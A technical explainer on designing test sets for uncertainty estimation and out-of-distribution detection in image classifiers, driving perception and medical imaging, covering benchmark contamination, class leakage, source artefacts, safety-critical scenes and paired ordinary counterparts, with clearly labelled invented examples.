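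The result can depend on which class the tester leaves out, so a single missing class is a weak basis for judging an uncertainty estimate. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained classifiers for scanned documents with memos, résumés, forms or scientific papers left out, five times for each missing class. One detector's AUROC on the missing class ranged from 0.82 for scientific papers to 0.91 for memos.

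Borrowing classes from another dataset leaves the deployed model unchanged and supplies far more unknown classes. Ideally, these are classes the model could encounter in use, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) recommend in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. For a street camera that sorts vehicles from animals, for example, statues of horses are better test images than deep-sea sponges. However, the borrowed images may contain objects from classes the model was taught, and they may differ from the training images in ways unrelated to class.

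### Near and far sets

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define near-OOD images as ones that look like the training images but show something else. Far-OOD images differ in both respects. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first release of the benchmark collection, follows much the same rule. Mukhoti and colleagues complain, however, that researchers choose pairs of datasets rather arbitrarily and have no measure of nearness that is independent of a model. (The graded distances of IS-OOD come later and still rely on the features of one network, CLIP.)

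OpenOOD v1.5 uses these sets:

| Known classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-1K, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by content. The near sets show distinct objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, patterns or scenery. They found no such rule for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover too much, so they called a set near if existing detectors did badly on it. ImageNet's near sets are therefore harder by definition, and the labels depend on how well the detectors of 2023 performed.

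SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which selects ImageNet-21K classes by their distance from the ImageNet-1K classes in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. The version in OpenOOD v1.5 has 49,000 images in 980 classes. NINCO is a much smaller, hand-checked set. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), for example, uses both. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

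A team that finds no suitable class can generate one. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pictures that resemble the training images but divide an ensemble of *T* classifiers. If $p_t$ is the set of class probabilities from classifier *t*, $\bar p$ is their average and *H* is entropy, the measure of disagreement is

$$I=H[\bar p]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H[p_t].$$

With two classifiers and two possible answers, the disagreement measure *I* is ln 2 (0.69) if each classifier gives probability 1 to a different answer. It is zero if both give each answer a probability of 0.5, because they agree that the picture is ambiguous. Detectors that were almost perfect on the standard pairs did worse on the generated images, though models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. But a generator designed to find disagreement is unlikely to produce an unknown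 object that every classifier confidently calls a cat, and such objects are the most important for a safety test.

### How the choice of set changes the verdict

The next table gives AUROC averaged over the near and far ImageNet sets. The ResNet-50 results come from Zhang and colleagues. The results for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

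| Detector | Model | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ViM | ResNet-50 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| MCM | CLIP | 0.601 | 0.848 |
| AdaNeg | CLIP | 0.767 | 0.964 |
| InterNeg | CLIP | 0.822 | 0.967 |

ViM beats the plain class probability by more than 7 points on the far sets but loses to it by 4 on the near sets. AdaNeg and InterNeg are practically tied on the far sets but 5.5 points apart on the near sets.

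The difference is clearer at a fixed threshold. When InterNeg accepts 95% of known images, it also accepts 0.4% of the iNaturalist plants and 70% of the SSB-hard images, so the plant result alone would make the problem look solved.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) offers an explanation. Detecting a new kind of input is a different task from judging how much deviation a known class permits, so a method built for one may not be good at the other. This is also a reason to keep some far inputs in the test. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on simple synthetic images of the kind a broken camera might produce. A surprising number of detectors failed to flag them, particularly those that did well on natural photographs.

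### Ranking classes by the model's own confidence

A fixed near set may be hard for one model and easy for another. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of images on which a ResNet-50 was confidently wrong. When Galil and colleagues tested 525 classifiers on it, ResNet-50 came last, which says more about how the set came about than about ResNet-50. They therefore build a separate test for each model:

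1. The tester starts with ImageNet-21K and removes the 1,000 known classes. Broader and narrower versions of them go too, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is a known class. So do classes that usually share a picture with a known one (pool tables and pool balls) and duplicates under another identifier.
2. The tester drops classes with fewer than 200 images. From each remaining class, 150 random images serve for ranking and 50 others for testing.
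3. The model classifies the 150 ranking images. Their mean confidence is the severity score of the class:

$$s(c)=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{x\in E_c}\kappa(x),$$

where $E_c$ is the set of ranking images for class *c* and κ(*x*) is the model's confidence on image *x*.

4. The tester sorts the classes by severity and slides a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one class at a time. Each position gives a group of classes with similar scores.
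5. The groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile become severity levels 0 to 10.
6. For each level, the tester computes AUROC between the unused test images of its classes and the ordinary ImageNet validation images.

As a small example, suppose the classifier of vehicles and animals has a mean confidence of 0.55 on chest X-rays, 0.62 on mushrooms, 0.70 on teapots, 0.81 on garden sheds, 0.90 on shipping containers and 0.96 on teddy bears. A window of two classes has five positions. Level 0 contains X-rays and mushrooms, level 5 contains teapots and sheds, and level 10 contains shipping containers and teddy bears.

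Step 2 prevents a selection error. With a limited number of images, some classes get a high score partly by luck. If the tester ranked and tested on the same images, that luck would make level 10 look harder than it is. New images from the same classes don't have this problem.

AUROC fell for all 525 classifiers as severity rose and was close to chance at level 10. Most unknown classes appeared at every level for at least one model, so difficulty depends largely on the combination of class and model. A few classes were hard for nearly every model. Every model classified more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that viceroys resemble closely enough to fool predators. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the application, and the published code lets the tester exclude such lookalikes.

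The levels also show where a method helps. ODIN, which adjusts the class probabilities to separate unknown inputs better, improved the AUROC of the best classifier by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10. CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average but was below the median at level 10.

Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough to choose a model, because the rankings at different levels are similar. Level 10 should probably be one of those levels, because in their results the rank correlation is 0.85 between levels 0 and 5 but only 0.38 between levels 0 and 10.

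### Can models with different tests be compared?

Two models face different classes at each level, but Galil and colleagues argue that the models' scores at level 10 are still comparable. Suppose model A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest classes than model B has on its own. By definition, A does at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so A must also beat B on them.

The argument is valid but narrow, as these invented AUROCs show:

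| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On A's hardest classes | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| On B's hardest classes | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A wins at level 10, by 0.60 to 0.55, and beats B on B's hardest classes, but B is far better on A's hardest classes. Level 10 therefore shows which model has the better worst case, which is useful in a safety test, but not which will do better on the unknown objects at a particular site. A similar argument works for level 0, but not for the nine levels between.

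The proof also assumes that the classes with the highest mean confidence are those with the lowest AUROC. This is only approximately true, because AUROC depends on how the confidences rank against those for images from known classes. A team choosing between models can avoid both problems by testing every candidate on every candidate's hardest classes. This takes little extra work because the images are already available.

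### Known objects in the unknown set

Removing known classes by name leaves a surprising number of known objects behind. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets in common use with ImageNet-1K and counted those that show an object from a known class:

| Set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
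| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The set that Galil and colleagues carefully filtered by name had an error rate of 38.2%. Some of these errors involve whole classes, such as "hayfield" in Places when "hay" is a known class. Others involve single images, such as a picture of the sky with an airplane in it.

These labelling errors penalise good models. In one example, a strong network correctly and confidently recognises a pole, a known class, beside a desert road, and the test counts this as a failure. A weaker network overlooks the pole, reports low confidence and gets credit for detecting an unknown image. On Species, known objects appeared in more than 85% of the images that one strong detector had wrongly accepted according to the labels. Removing such images also widened the differences between detectors. FPR95 on Species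 fell by 26 points for the class probability and by 33 for Mahalanobis distance.

A little arithmetic shows how much a given level of contamination matters. Suppose a share *c* of the set shows known objects, and a detector treats these exactly like ordinary known images but separates all the truly unknown ones perfectly. Its AUROC is

$$(1-c)\times 1+c\times 0.5=1-\frac{c}{2}.$$

For SSB-hard, with *c* = 0.416, this is 0.79. InterNeg scored 0.80, which is possible because known objects in the background tend to get less confidence than ordinary known images. But a set on which a flawless detector might get 0.79 is of little use for judging one that gets 0.80. On the clean NINCO images, InterNeg had an AUROC of 0.84 and still accepted 61% at the 95% threshold, so contamination alone doesn't explain its poor results on near-OOD images.

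Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO by hand because a program that could find every known object would already have solved the problem the set is meant to test. They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an orangutan class, but accepted the northern elephant seal because ImageNet's sea lion class doesn't include it. Then they looked at every image, with a network's five best guesses on screen to help them remember the thousand known classes. They removed any image that showed even part of a known object, any doubtful case, and any image that didn't show the unknown object itself, such as a photograph of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

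Few teams will check 49,000 images this way, but they can inspect a random sample. If none of 400 sampled images contains a known object, the share of images in the whole set that do is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. If 40 of the 400 contain one, the team should clean the set before using it.

### A trained class labelled as unknown

A different mistake can push AUROC below chance. Balachandran audited a detector for scanned documents that measures how a network's internal features respond when parts of the network are switched off, then computes the Mahalanobis distance between this response and those of the training documents. With memos as the unknown class, AUROC was 0.326, so reversing the detector's scores would have given 0.674.

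This happened because the network had learned the class "memo" in training, and the reference set for the distance included the training memos. The detector correctly scored new memos as familiar, but the test counted that as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, AUROC was 0.911.

A known class treated as unknown can score above or below 0.5, because some classes lie nearer the centre of the training data than others. If each known class is tested this way in turn, the AUROCs average about 0.5, with central classes below and outlying ones above. Balachandran's later experiments fit this pattern. When five CIFAR-10 classes were treated as unknown but kept in the reference set, Mahalanobis AUROC on a ResNet-50 ranged from 0.25 to 0.73, with a mean of 0.48. Mistaking a known class for an unknown one can therefore produce an AUROC of 0.6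 as well as one of 0.3, though 0.6 looks less suspicious.

Balachandran proposes a check that needs no retraining. It uses the network's features to compare how well a simple linear classifier, trained with labels, and two standard detectors that use no such labels (Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance) separate the supposedly unknown class from the known ones. The check raises an alarm if the linear classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 while both detectors stay below 0.65. If the network was trained on the class, the linear classifier separates it almost perfectly because the network learned to tell it from the others, whereas a truly new class that is hard to detect is often hard to separate even with labels. In a text experiment, the detectors scored AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60 on a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware that was absent from training, but the linear classifier reached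 only 0.88, so the check raised no alarm.

In a controlled trial, the check found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean cases. Both misses involved the class "cat", which lies at the edge of the data. The false alarm came from a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set, a pair that is hard even without a leak. When Balachandran applied the check to 24 standard pairs of datasets, this pair again caused the only alarm. A leak is therefore more likely in a split that a team makes itself than in the usual benchmarks.

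These rates are uncertain because the 52 cases share four networks. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 70% to 97%. The check caught the original memo leak in only two of five training runs when applied to the network's ordinary features, as Balachandran recommends. Balachandran is the sole author and works independently, so another group should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the rates. The explanation of the leak is better supported, because removing the class reversed the result in both documents and text.

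A team that has the training labels should start with the simpler step of comparing the training classes with the supposedly unknown test classes, looking for the same class under different names. It should also check whether any example outliers used in training overlap with the test classes, since this makes a detector look better than it is. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first version of OpenOOD had this overlap, which silently turned the detection of unknown classes into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 uses different unknown classes for training, tuning and testing.

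### Detecting the source instead of the class

Images borrowed from another dataset often differ from the training images in resolution, cropping, compression or camera. A detector can then use these differences to separate the two sets, regardless of what the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues excluded two once-popular sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because visible artefacts made detection trivial.

Balachandran's audit lists STL-10 as a near-OOD set, but on the audit's figures it would be a poor test of unknown classes. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but its images are originally 96 pixels wide instead of 32. A detector that responded only to class would have an AUROC of at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, from separating the tenth class perfectly and performing at chance on the other nine. The better of the two distance detectors reached 0.80 on a ResNet-50, and the linear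 classifier with labels reached 1.00, so much of what they detected must have been the source of the images.

File format could have a similar effect. JPEG compression leaves faint square blocks, so if all the known images are JPEGs and the unknown ones are not, a detector might respond to the blocks. Converting every image to the same size and format helps, but it can't remove the traces of earlier compression.

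A better safeguard is to collect images of known classes from the same source as the unknown ones. Suppose the vehicle and animal classifier was trained on dashboard camera images and the mushrooms come from a photo-sharing site. The tester should also take photos of cats and cars from that site. If the detector gives them the same low confidence as the mushrooms, it is responding to the site. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for ImageNet in what they call full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted, stylised and newly collected images of the known classes to the ordinary ones. Every method they tried performed considerably worse on this test.

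### Models pretrained on web data

For some models it may be impossible to find an unseen class. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which probably included mushrooms, teddy bears and viceroy butterflies. When Xu and colleagues test CLIP with ImageNet as the known classes, "unknown" means only that a class isn't on the list of permitted answers.

InterNeg directly uses what CLIP has learned. It compares each image with the names of the known classes and with 2,000 other WordNet words, chosen because they match the known classes poorly. SSB-hard draws on ImageNet-21K, whose classes also come from WordNet, so the extra words can include the names of SSB-hard classes. InterNeg's near-OOD score therefore shows how well CLIP recognises things outside the known classes. That is a reasonable requirement for a product that must reject unsupported requests, but it reveals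 little about how CLIP would respond to something absent from its training data.

Milder forms of the problem affect ordinary classifiers. Some of the 525 models that Galil and colleagues tested were pretrained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on ImageNet-1K, so they had seen labelled images from the classes that the test treats as unknown. Galil and colleagues found that such pretraining improves detection, and that at levels 0 to 3 it helps more than any other training method they compared. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the test classes. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining also helped on NINCO, where most classes come from a collection meant to exclude ImageNet-21K classes, so familiarity with the exact classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

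A tester who wants unseen classes needs things the training data could not have contained, such as a product launched after data collection ended, a part from an unreleased machine, or an object made for the test. Even these may resemble something familiar. For example, a classifier of vehicles and animals would be right to call a newly released electric scooter a vehicle.

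## Selecting rare and safety-critical situations

Distance from the training data and absence from the list of known classes both indicate how unfamiliar an input is, but not how much harm an error would do. For example, a sofa may be as unfamiliar to a car's object detector on the pavement as on a motorway, but failing to detect it is far more dangerous on the motorway.

A *safety-critical* input is one on which a confident but wrong output could cause serious harm. Sahu and Carlan define a critical scenario as one in which the model performs so poorly that the whole system no longer meets its safety goals. Neither definition requires a critical scene to be unusual, and even a very strange scene can be harmless.

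### Rarity and danger

| | An error does little harm | An error could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A bin at the kerb, mistaken for a letterbox | A child at a crossing |
| Rare | A hot-air balloon above the horizon | A sofa on an unlit motorway |

A team that selects scenes only by rarity would test the balloon and the sofa but leave out the child. If it instead took dangerous scenes from ordinary recordings, it would test the child but probably miss the sofa. The test should also include a few balloons, because a car that brakes hard for one endangers the traffic behind it. Scenes like the bin show whether the model's confidence stays high where it should.

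Some datasets mix up the two properties. LostAndFound, an older set of German street scenes with objects on the road, labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although the usual training data contain both, as Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. A detector that recognises a child as a person and reports little uncertainty is right, but it is scored as wrong under these labels.

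The same confusion affects newer *long-tail* datasets, which collect situations that each occur rarely. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a long-tail dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo with other datasets by having a language model rate the "rarity" of scenes from 0 to 100, but the rating instructions also covered complexity and risk. A high score could therefore mean a rare scene, a dangerous one or both. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) defines part of the long tail in its set of 1,000 scenarios by frequency alone. Night driving counts as long-tail because 88% of the scenes in the reference dataset took place by day, although night driving is common on real roads.

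*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the useful condition that something unusual counts only if it changes what the car does, for example by making it brake or change lanes, so the sofa counts but the balloon doesn't.

### Severity, exposure and the chance to intervene

Safety engineers set priorities through a *hazard analysis*. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard on three factors: severity of the possible injuries, exposure (how often the vehicle is in the situation) and controllability (how likely the driver or someone else is to prevent the harm). These ratings don't cover how often the model is confident and wrong, so the test has to measure that. The following invented figures for 100 million km of driving combine all four factors.

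| | Child at a crossing | Sofa on an unlit motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Share with a confident error | 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 10 |
| Share of those errors that end in a crash | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Crashes | 1 | 3 |

The sofa is 100,000 times rarer than the child but causes three times as many crashes. Nobody could know this before the test, because it depends on how often the model is confidently wrong about sofas. Low exposure is therefore a poor reason to leave a hazard out. Exposure is more useful for deciding where to get the data, since ordinary recordings contain plenty of children at crossings but hardly any sofas.

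The chance to intervene before an error does harm affects which situations to prioritize. A confident error by the model may do little harm if a doctor reads every scan anyway, but it can go unnoticed for months if the system files scans as normal without anyone looking at them. A warning must also come early enough to act on. With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 78 m to stop, so no uncertainty estimate can help when a sofa falls off a truck 10 m ahead. The test should include sofas that the sensors can detect from more than 78 m away.

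### Where the scenes come from

The easiest way to find these situations is to have engineers, professional drivers or doctors list what could go wrong, including hazards that have never yet caused an accident. The list reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it, and it doesn't provide images or show how often each hazard occurs. *SteerVLA* (2026), for example, tests a driving model on 11 categories that its developers picked from a simulated benchmark because they believed these were long-tail.

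Accident records show which hazards hurt people. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety showing that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. Investigators can reconstruct a crash from skid marks, vehicle data and witness statements, and a tester can rebuild it in a simulator or on a test track. But most recorded crashes involved human drivers, whose weaknesses differ from a machine's. Tired people crash on empty roads, for example. A man in a chicken costume might confuse a camera system, but he won't appear in crash records because people recognise him easily.

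Operating logs contain real sensor data from the system itself. Testers can search them for interventions, where a safety driver took over, and near misses, which software detects from hard braking or a short time to collision. Xu and colleagues note that time to collision is hard to measure for something without a fixed shape, such as a flock of birds. They instead searched Waymo's logs with a combination of rules and language models. In a case study of 6.39 million miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles (0.1%), and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. Huang and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of front-camera clips and sent the harder ones to experts, who confirmed 82% of them.

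These percentages show what share of the selected clips were worth keeping, but not how many such clips the software missed. To estimate that, people would have to review a random sample of the rejected clips. If one in 1,000 rejected Waymo clips were long-tail, the rejected logs would contain roughly 6,400 long-tail miles, three times as many as the reviewers kept.

Selecting scenes from logs also favours hazards that the vehicle detected. Xu and colleagues' rules depend on automatic labels for nearby objects, so an object that the labelling software misses can't trigger them. The condition that the car must change its behaviour also excludes scenes in which the car drove confidently past something it should have braked for, which would be among the most valuable scenes for testing confidence.

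Using scenes taken directly from interventions also repeats the error of selecting test data by the model's mistakes. The tester can avoid this by identifying the hazard in each incident and collecting new scenes that contain it. If a safety driver took over because the car overlooked a ladder, the test should include other ladders on other roads.

Researchers can stage rare scenes and label them precisely. Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic. When a vehicle approached, they stopped recording and removed the object. They staged 68 of their 70 sequences this way and came across the objects in the other two in ordinary traffic, during several hours of recording. They also checked that their objects didn't appear in the training data under a catch-all label such as "other object". However, their car never exceeded 50 km/h, and some situations,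 such as a child running into the road, can't be staged safely.

Testers can use a simulator to place a child in front of a car travelling at any speed. Image generators can add variety, but the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator steered towards dangerous scenes may keep producing the same few kinds. Testers can also use software to search a simulator for situations that cause failures, but this needs its own precautions.

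### What long-tail driving sets score

Waymo's set has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories such as construction sites, cyclists and debris. For a critical moment in each segment, experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. The main score measures driving quality by giving a model's planned path the rating of the path it matches. The score falls as the plan departs from the rated paths, but never below 4. It does not depend on the model's confidence, so a model that turns right where every rated path turns left gets a 4 whether it was 51% or 99% sure.

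*SUPER-AD* (2025) reports high calibration errors in end-to-end driving systems, which plan a path directly from sensor data, so their confidence on these segments would be worth measuring. A tester could have the model return a confidence with each path and check whether that confidence is lower for paths that score below 6, the minimum to count as safe and feasible. Only the 479 validation segments have public ratings.

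Waymo's raters also marked the earliest frame in which each critical event was visible, and the model's uncertainty should have risen by then. The marks may be slightly late, because the raters were told to pick a frame in which the vehicle had already begun to react.

nuReasoning uses 20,000 clips to test answers to questions about the scene and the quality of planned paths. Most clips also have labels that rate alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. A tester could use these labels to separate confident choices of unsafe actions from confident choices of merely suboptimal ones. The labels are judgements, not observed outcomes. A language model proposed them, and experts agreed with 76% of them before making corrections.

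### What road-anomaly sets show about uncertainty

Road-anomaly benchmarks come closer to testing uncertainty, because the model must score how likely each pixel or laser point is to belong to an unknown object. Chan and colleagues made two sets of photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 pictures from the web with something unfamiliar, such as an animal, anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 pictures with an object on the road ahead, so it selects for danger as well as unfamiliarity. The STU set uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

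For the next table, the tester sets the threshold to flag 95% of the anomalous pixels or points, then measures the share of ordinary ones that are also flagged (lower is better). This reverses the roles of known and unknown inputs in the FPR95 used earlier for images.

| Uncertainty score | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | STU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (on STU, highest raw score) | 72% | 17% | 81% |
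| Monte Carlo dropout | 70% | 51% | 82% |
| Ensemble | 91% | 77% | 58% |

Dropout is about as good as the plain class probability on RoadAnomaly21, but it flags three times as many ordinary pixels on RoadObstacle21. The ensemble is the worst of the three on photographs and the best on laser data. The table can't show why, because the sensors, networks and objects all differ. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a ranking from one set will hold on another. The results also depend on which scenes are in the set. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists 37% for the ensemble on STU's 19 validation sequences, against 58% in the main results.

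Even at the ensemble's 58%, an alarm would be useless. Nekrasov and colleagues found that their models often labelled unknown objects as known ones with high confidence. In one scene, the model confidently labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle. The researchers also scored only points within 50 m, although they had labelled objects up to 150 m away. A car at 100 km/h needs more than 50 m to stop, so the results don't cover the distances that matter for debris on a motorway.

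Good test data is even scarcer for bad weather. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra pictures at night and in extreme weather but left them out of their experiments because they differed so much from the training data. That difference is a reason to include them in a test of uncertainty. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 33 LiDAR and camera sequences with unknown objects, some staged and some met in traffic, in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow and at night. They count an unknown object only if it is on or right beside the surface where vehicles drive, which excludes objects such as a distant bench.

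DriveOSS has 16 test sequences, with only two each for night, cloud, rain and snow. Clear-weather sequences contain 77% of the laser points on unknown objects, so a score pooled over all points mostly reflects performance in clear weather.

Results like those in the table measure only how well a detector ranks pixels or points. A system that has to act also needs a threshold. Yan and colleagues choose theirs on validation data and keep it for the test, as a deployed system would have to. For one of its measures, *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold that gives the best result on the test data, which makes the detectors look better than they would in use.

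### Rare diseases and unfamiliar scanners

For medical models, critical cases arise when a disease is rare or when the hospital uses an unfamiliar scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues measured confidence under real changes of this kind and found a trade-off between calibration on shifted images and calibration on familiar ones. A test set containing only scans from the new scanner would not show that a method that does well on them may be less well calibrated on familiar images.

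If a rare disease appears in one in 5,000 scans, finding 100 cases takes about 500,000 scans. Teams may instead use the archive of a specialist hospital, which has many cases but probably also different scanners. A model could then pass the test by giving high uncertainty to any scan from an unfamiliar scanner, so the tester should also include ordinary scans from that hospital and, if possible, some rare cases from elsewhere.

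The labels also need checking, because the radiologist may have missed the disease and originally reported the scan as normal. A later biopsy or follow-up scan gives a more reliable label.

In medicine, too, the rarest conditions are not always the most dangerous to miss. A collapsed lung is a fairly common emergency, and a patient could die if a model confidently labels the X-ray "normal". A heart on the right side of the chest is much rarer, but overlooking it often does no immediate harm. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray, so X-rays with skin folds are good ordinary cases to test alongside collapsed lungs.

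### Ordinary scenes that look alike

To detect a model that is always uncertain, a test set needs to pair every critical scene with an *ordinary counterpart*, a harmless scene that looks similar and on which the model should be right and confident. The counterpart should come from the same road or hospital and be recorded with the same sensor in similar light, so that a model can't pass just by being uncertain whenever a scene is dark.

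Genilotti and colleagues note that every picture in RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contains an anomaly. Testers can count false alarms outside the anomaly in each picture, but they can't measure how often a detector raises an alarm on a clear road. Genilotti and colleagues instead used AnoVox, a simulated set of 1,850 frames from 10 road scenes. About 15% of the frames contain an anomaly.

Genilotti and colleagues found that, on one network, a detector called PatchCore separated frames with an anomaly from frames without one almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But it was very poor at locating the anomaly, with an average precision of 0.02 out of 1. They attribute this to the way PatchCore discards information about position. Another possibility is that it responds to something else that differs between the frames. A tester could check this with closely matched pairs, by rendering each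 scene with and without the object and seeing whether the score changes.

The tester also has to check that the model classifies the harmless counterpart correctly. If the model mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung, it should have low confidence, so the image can't be used to count needless refusals.

### A plan for twenty hazards

Suppose a team building a street camera system wants to test 20 hazards. It takes eight from an expert list, five from crash records and seven from logs, then stages or simulates the scenes. These are five of the hazards, with their counterparts:

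| Hazard | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|
| A child steps out from between parked cars | A child walks along the pavement behind the same cars |
| A sofa lies on the road | A dark patch of new tarmac of the same size |
| A person lies on the road | The long shadow of someone on the pavement |
| An overturned truck blocks the lane | The same truck stands upright in a lay-by |
| A ladder lies on the road | Worn road markings with similar stripes |

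The team records each hazard at three distances, by day and by night, and with two different objects or people, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 variants of each hazard and 240 critical scenes in total. Each critical scene has a counterpart with the same distance and light, so neither distance nor light can explain a difference in confidence between the two. The counterparts bring the total to 480 scenes.

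The system acts when the model's confidence is above 0.90. A pair passes if the model makes no confident error on the critical scene and the system acts on the ordinary one. The table compares three invented models, which all interpret the ordinary scenes correctly.

| Model | Confident errors in 240 critical scenes | Refusals in 240 ordinary scenes | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uncertain | 0 | 240 | 0 |
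| Always confident | 90 | 0 | 150 |
| Selective | 12 | 19 | 209 |

(The selective model's 31 failures fall in different pairs.) Without the counterparts, the model that is always uncertain would have come first.

The selective model makes confident errors in only 5% of the critical scenes, or 12 scenes. But if all 12 involve the person lying on the road, the model fails every variant of that hazard, so the team should report results for each hazard as well as the total. The 12 variants are also too similar to count as 12 independent pieces of evidence.

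### Unimagined hazards and unrecorded ones

Experts can list only the hazards they can imagine. A team can roughly estimate how many are missing by having two groups write lists independently. Suppose one group lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, for a total of 23 different hazards. The first group found 12 of the second group's 15 hazards, or 80%. If the groups think independently, this suggests that the first group found about 80% of all hazards, so there are about 20/0.8 = 25 in all and both groups missed about two. But people with similar training tend to think of the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. At least one group should therefore include people from outside the project, such as tow-truck drivers or nurses.

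Anomaly sets are another reply to the objection, because they test whether a model can detect unfamiliar objects in general. If a detector responds to chairs, ladders and stuffed toys that were not in its training data, there is some reason to hope that it will respond to an object nobody listed. Chan and colleagues warn that their sets are nowhere near large enough to represent every type of anomaly and that a good score does not guarantee safety.

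Sahu and Carlan propose a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs while the system is running, to cover situations missing from the test data. The team then uses failures the monitor misses to decide what to add to the next test set, but some of those failures will be accidents. The monitor can also fail on the same inputs as the uncertainty estimate, especially if both use the same network's features.

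The corresponding objection to logs is that they contain only situations the current system has encountered. For example, a fleet that stays in the depot when it snows collects no data on driving in snow. Waymo's dataset partly avoids this problem by including manual as well as autonomous driving. A company can also send human drivers, in cars with the same sensors, to places where the system isn't yet allowed to operate.

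Logs also become outdated, because a new version of the system will have different weaknesses. For perception, the team can run the new model on old recordings, since the images don't depend on the model's output. This works less well for planning. If the new system would have braked two seconds earlier, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and the team needs a simulator or a new drive.

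## Searching for inputs on which the model is confidently wrong

Expert lists and operating logs both miss hazards, so testers also use software to search for failures, either by selecting inputs from a large unlabelled pool or by altering inputs until the model fails. Selecting and labelling the inputs with the highest estimated uncertainty finds many errors but hardly any confident ones, because confident errors have low estimated uncertainty.

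### The blind spot of uncertainty-based selection

Suppose the classifier of vehicles and animals has processed 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and the system acts when the classifier's confidence is above 0.90. The numbers are invented, and the team doesn't know the values in the last column.

| Confidence | Photographs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 1,500 | 300 |
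| Above 0.90 | 8,000 | 80 |

If the team can label only 500 photographs and chooses those on which the model is least confident, it finds 200 errors, but none of the 80 confident errors that would make the system act wrongly. A random 500 would contain about 29 errors, four of them confident. A random 500 from the top row would contain about five errors, but would give a fair estimate of how often confident answers are wrong.

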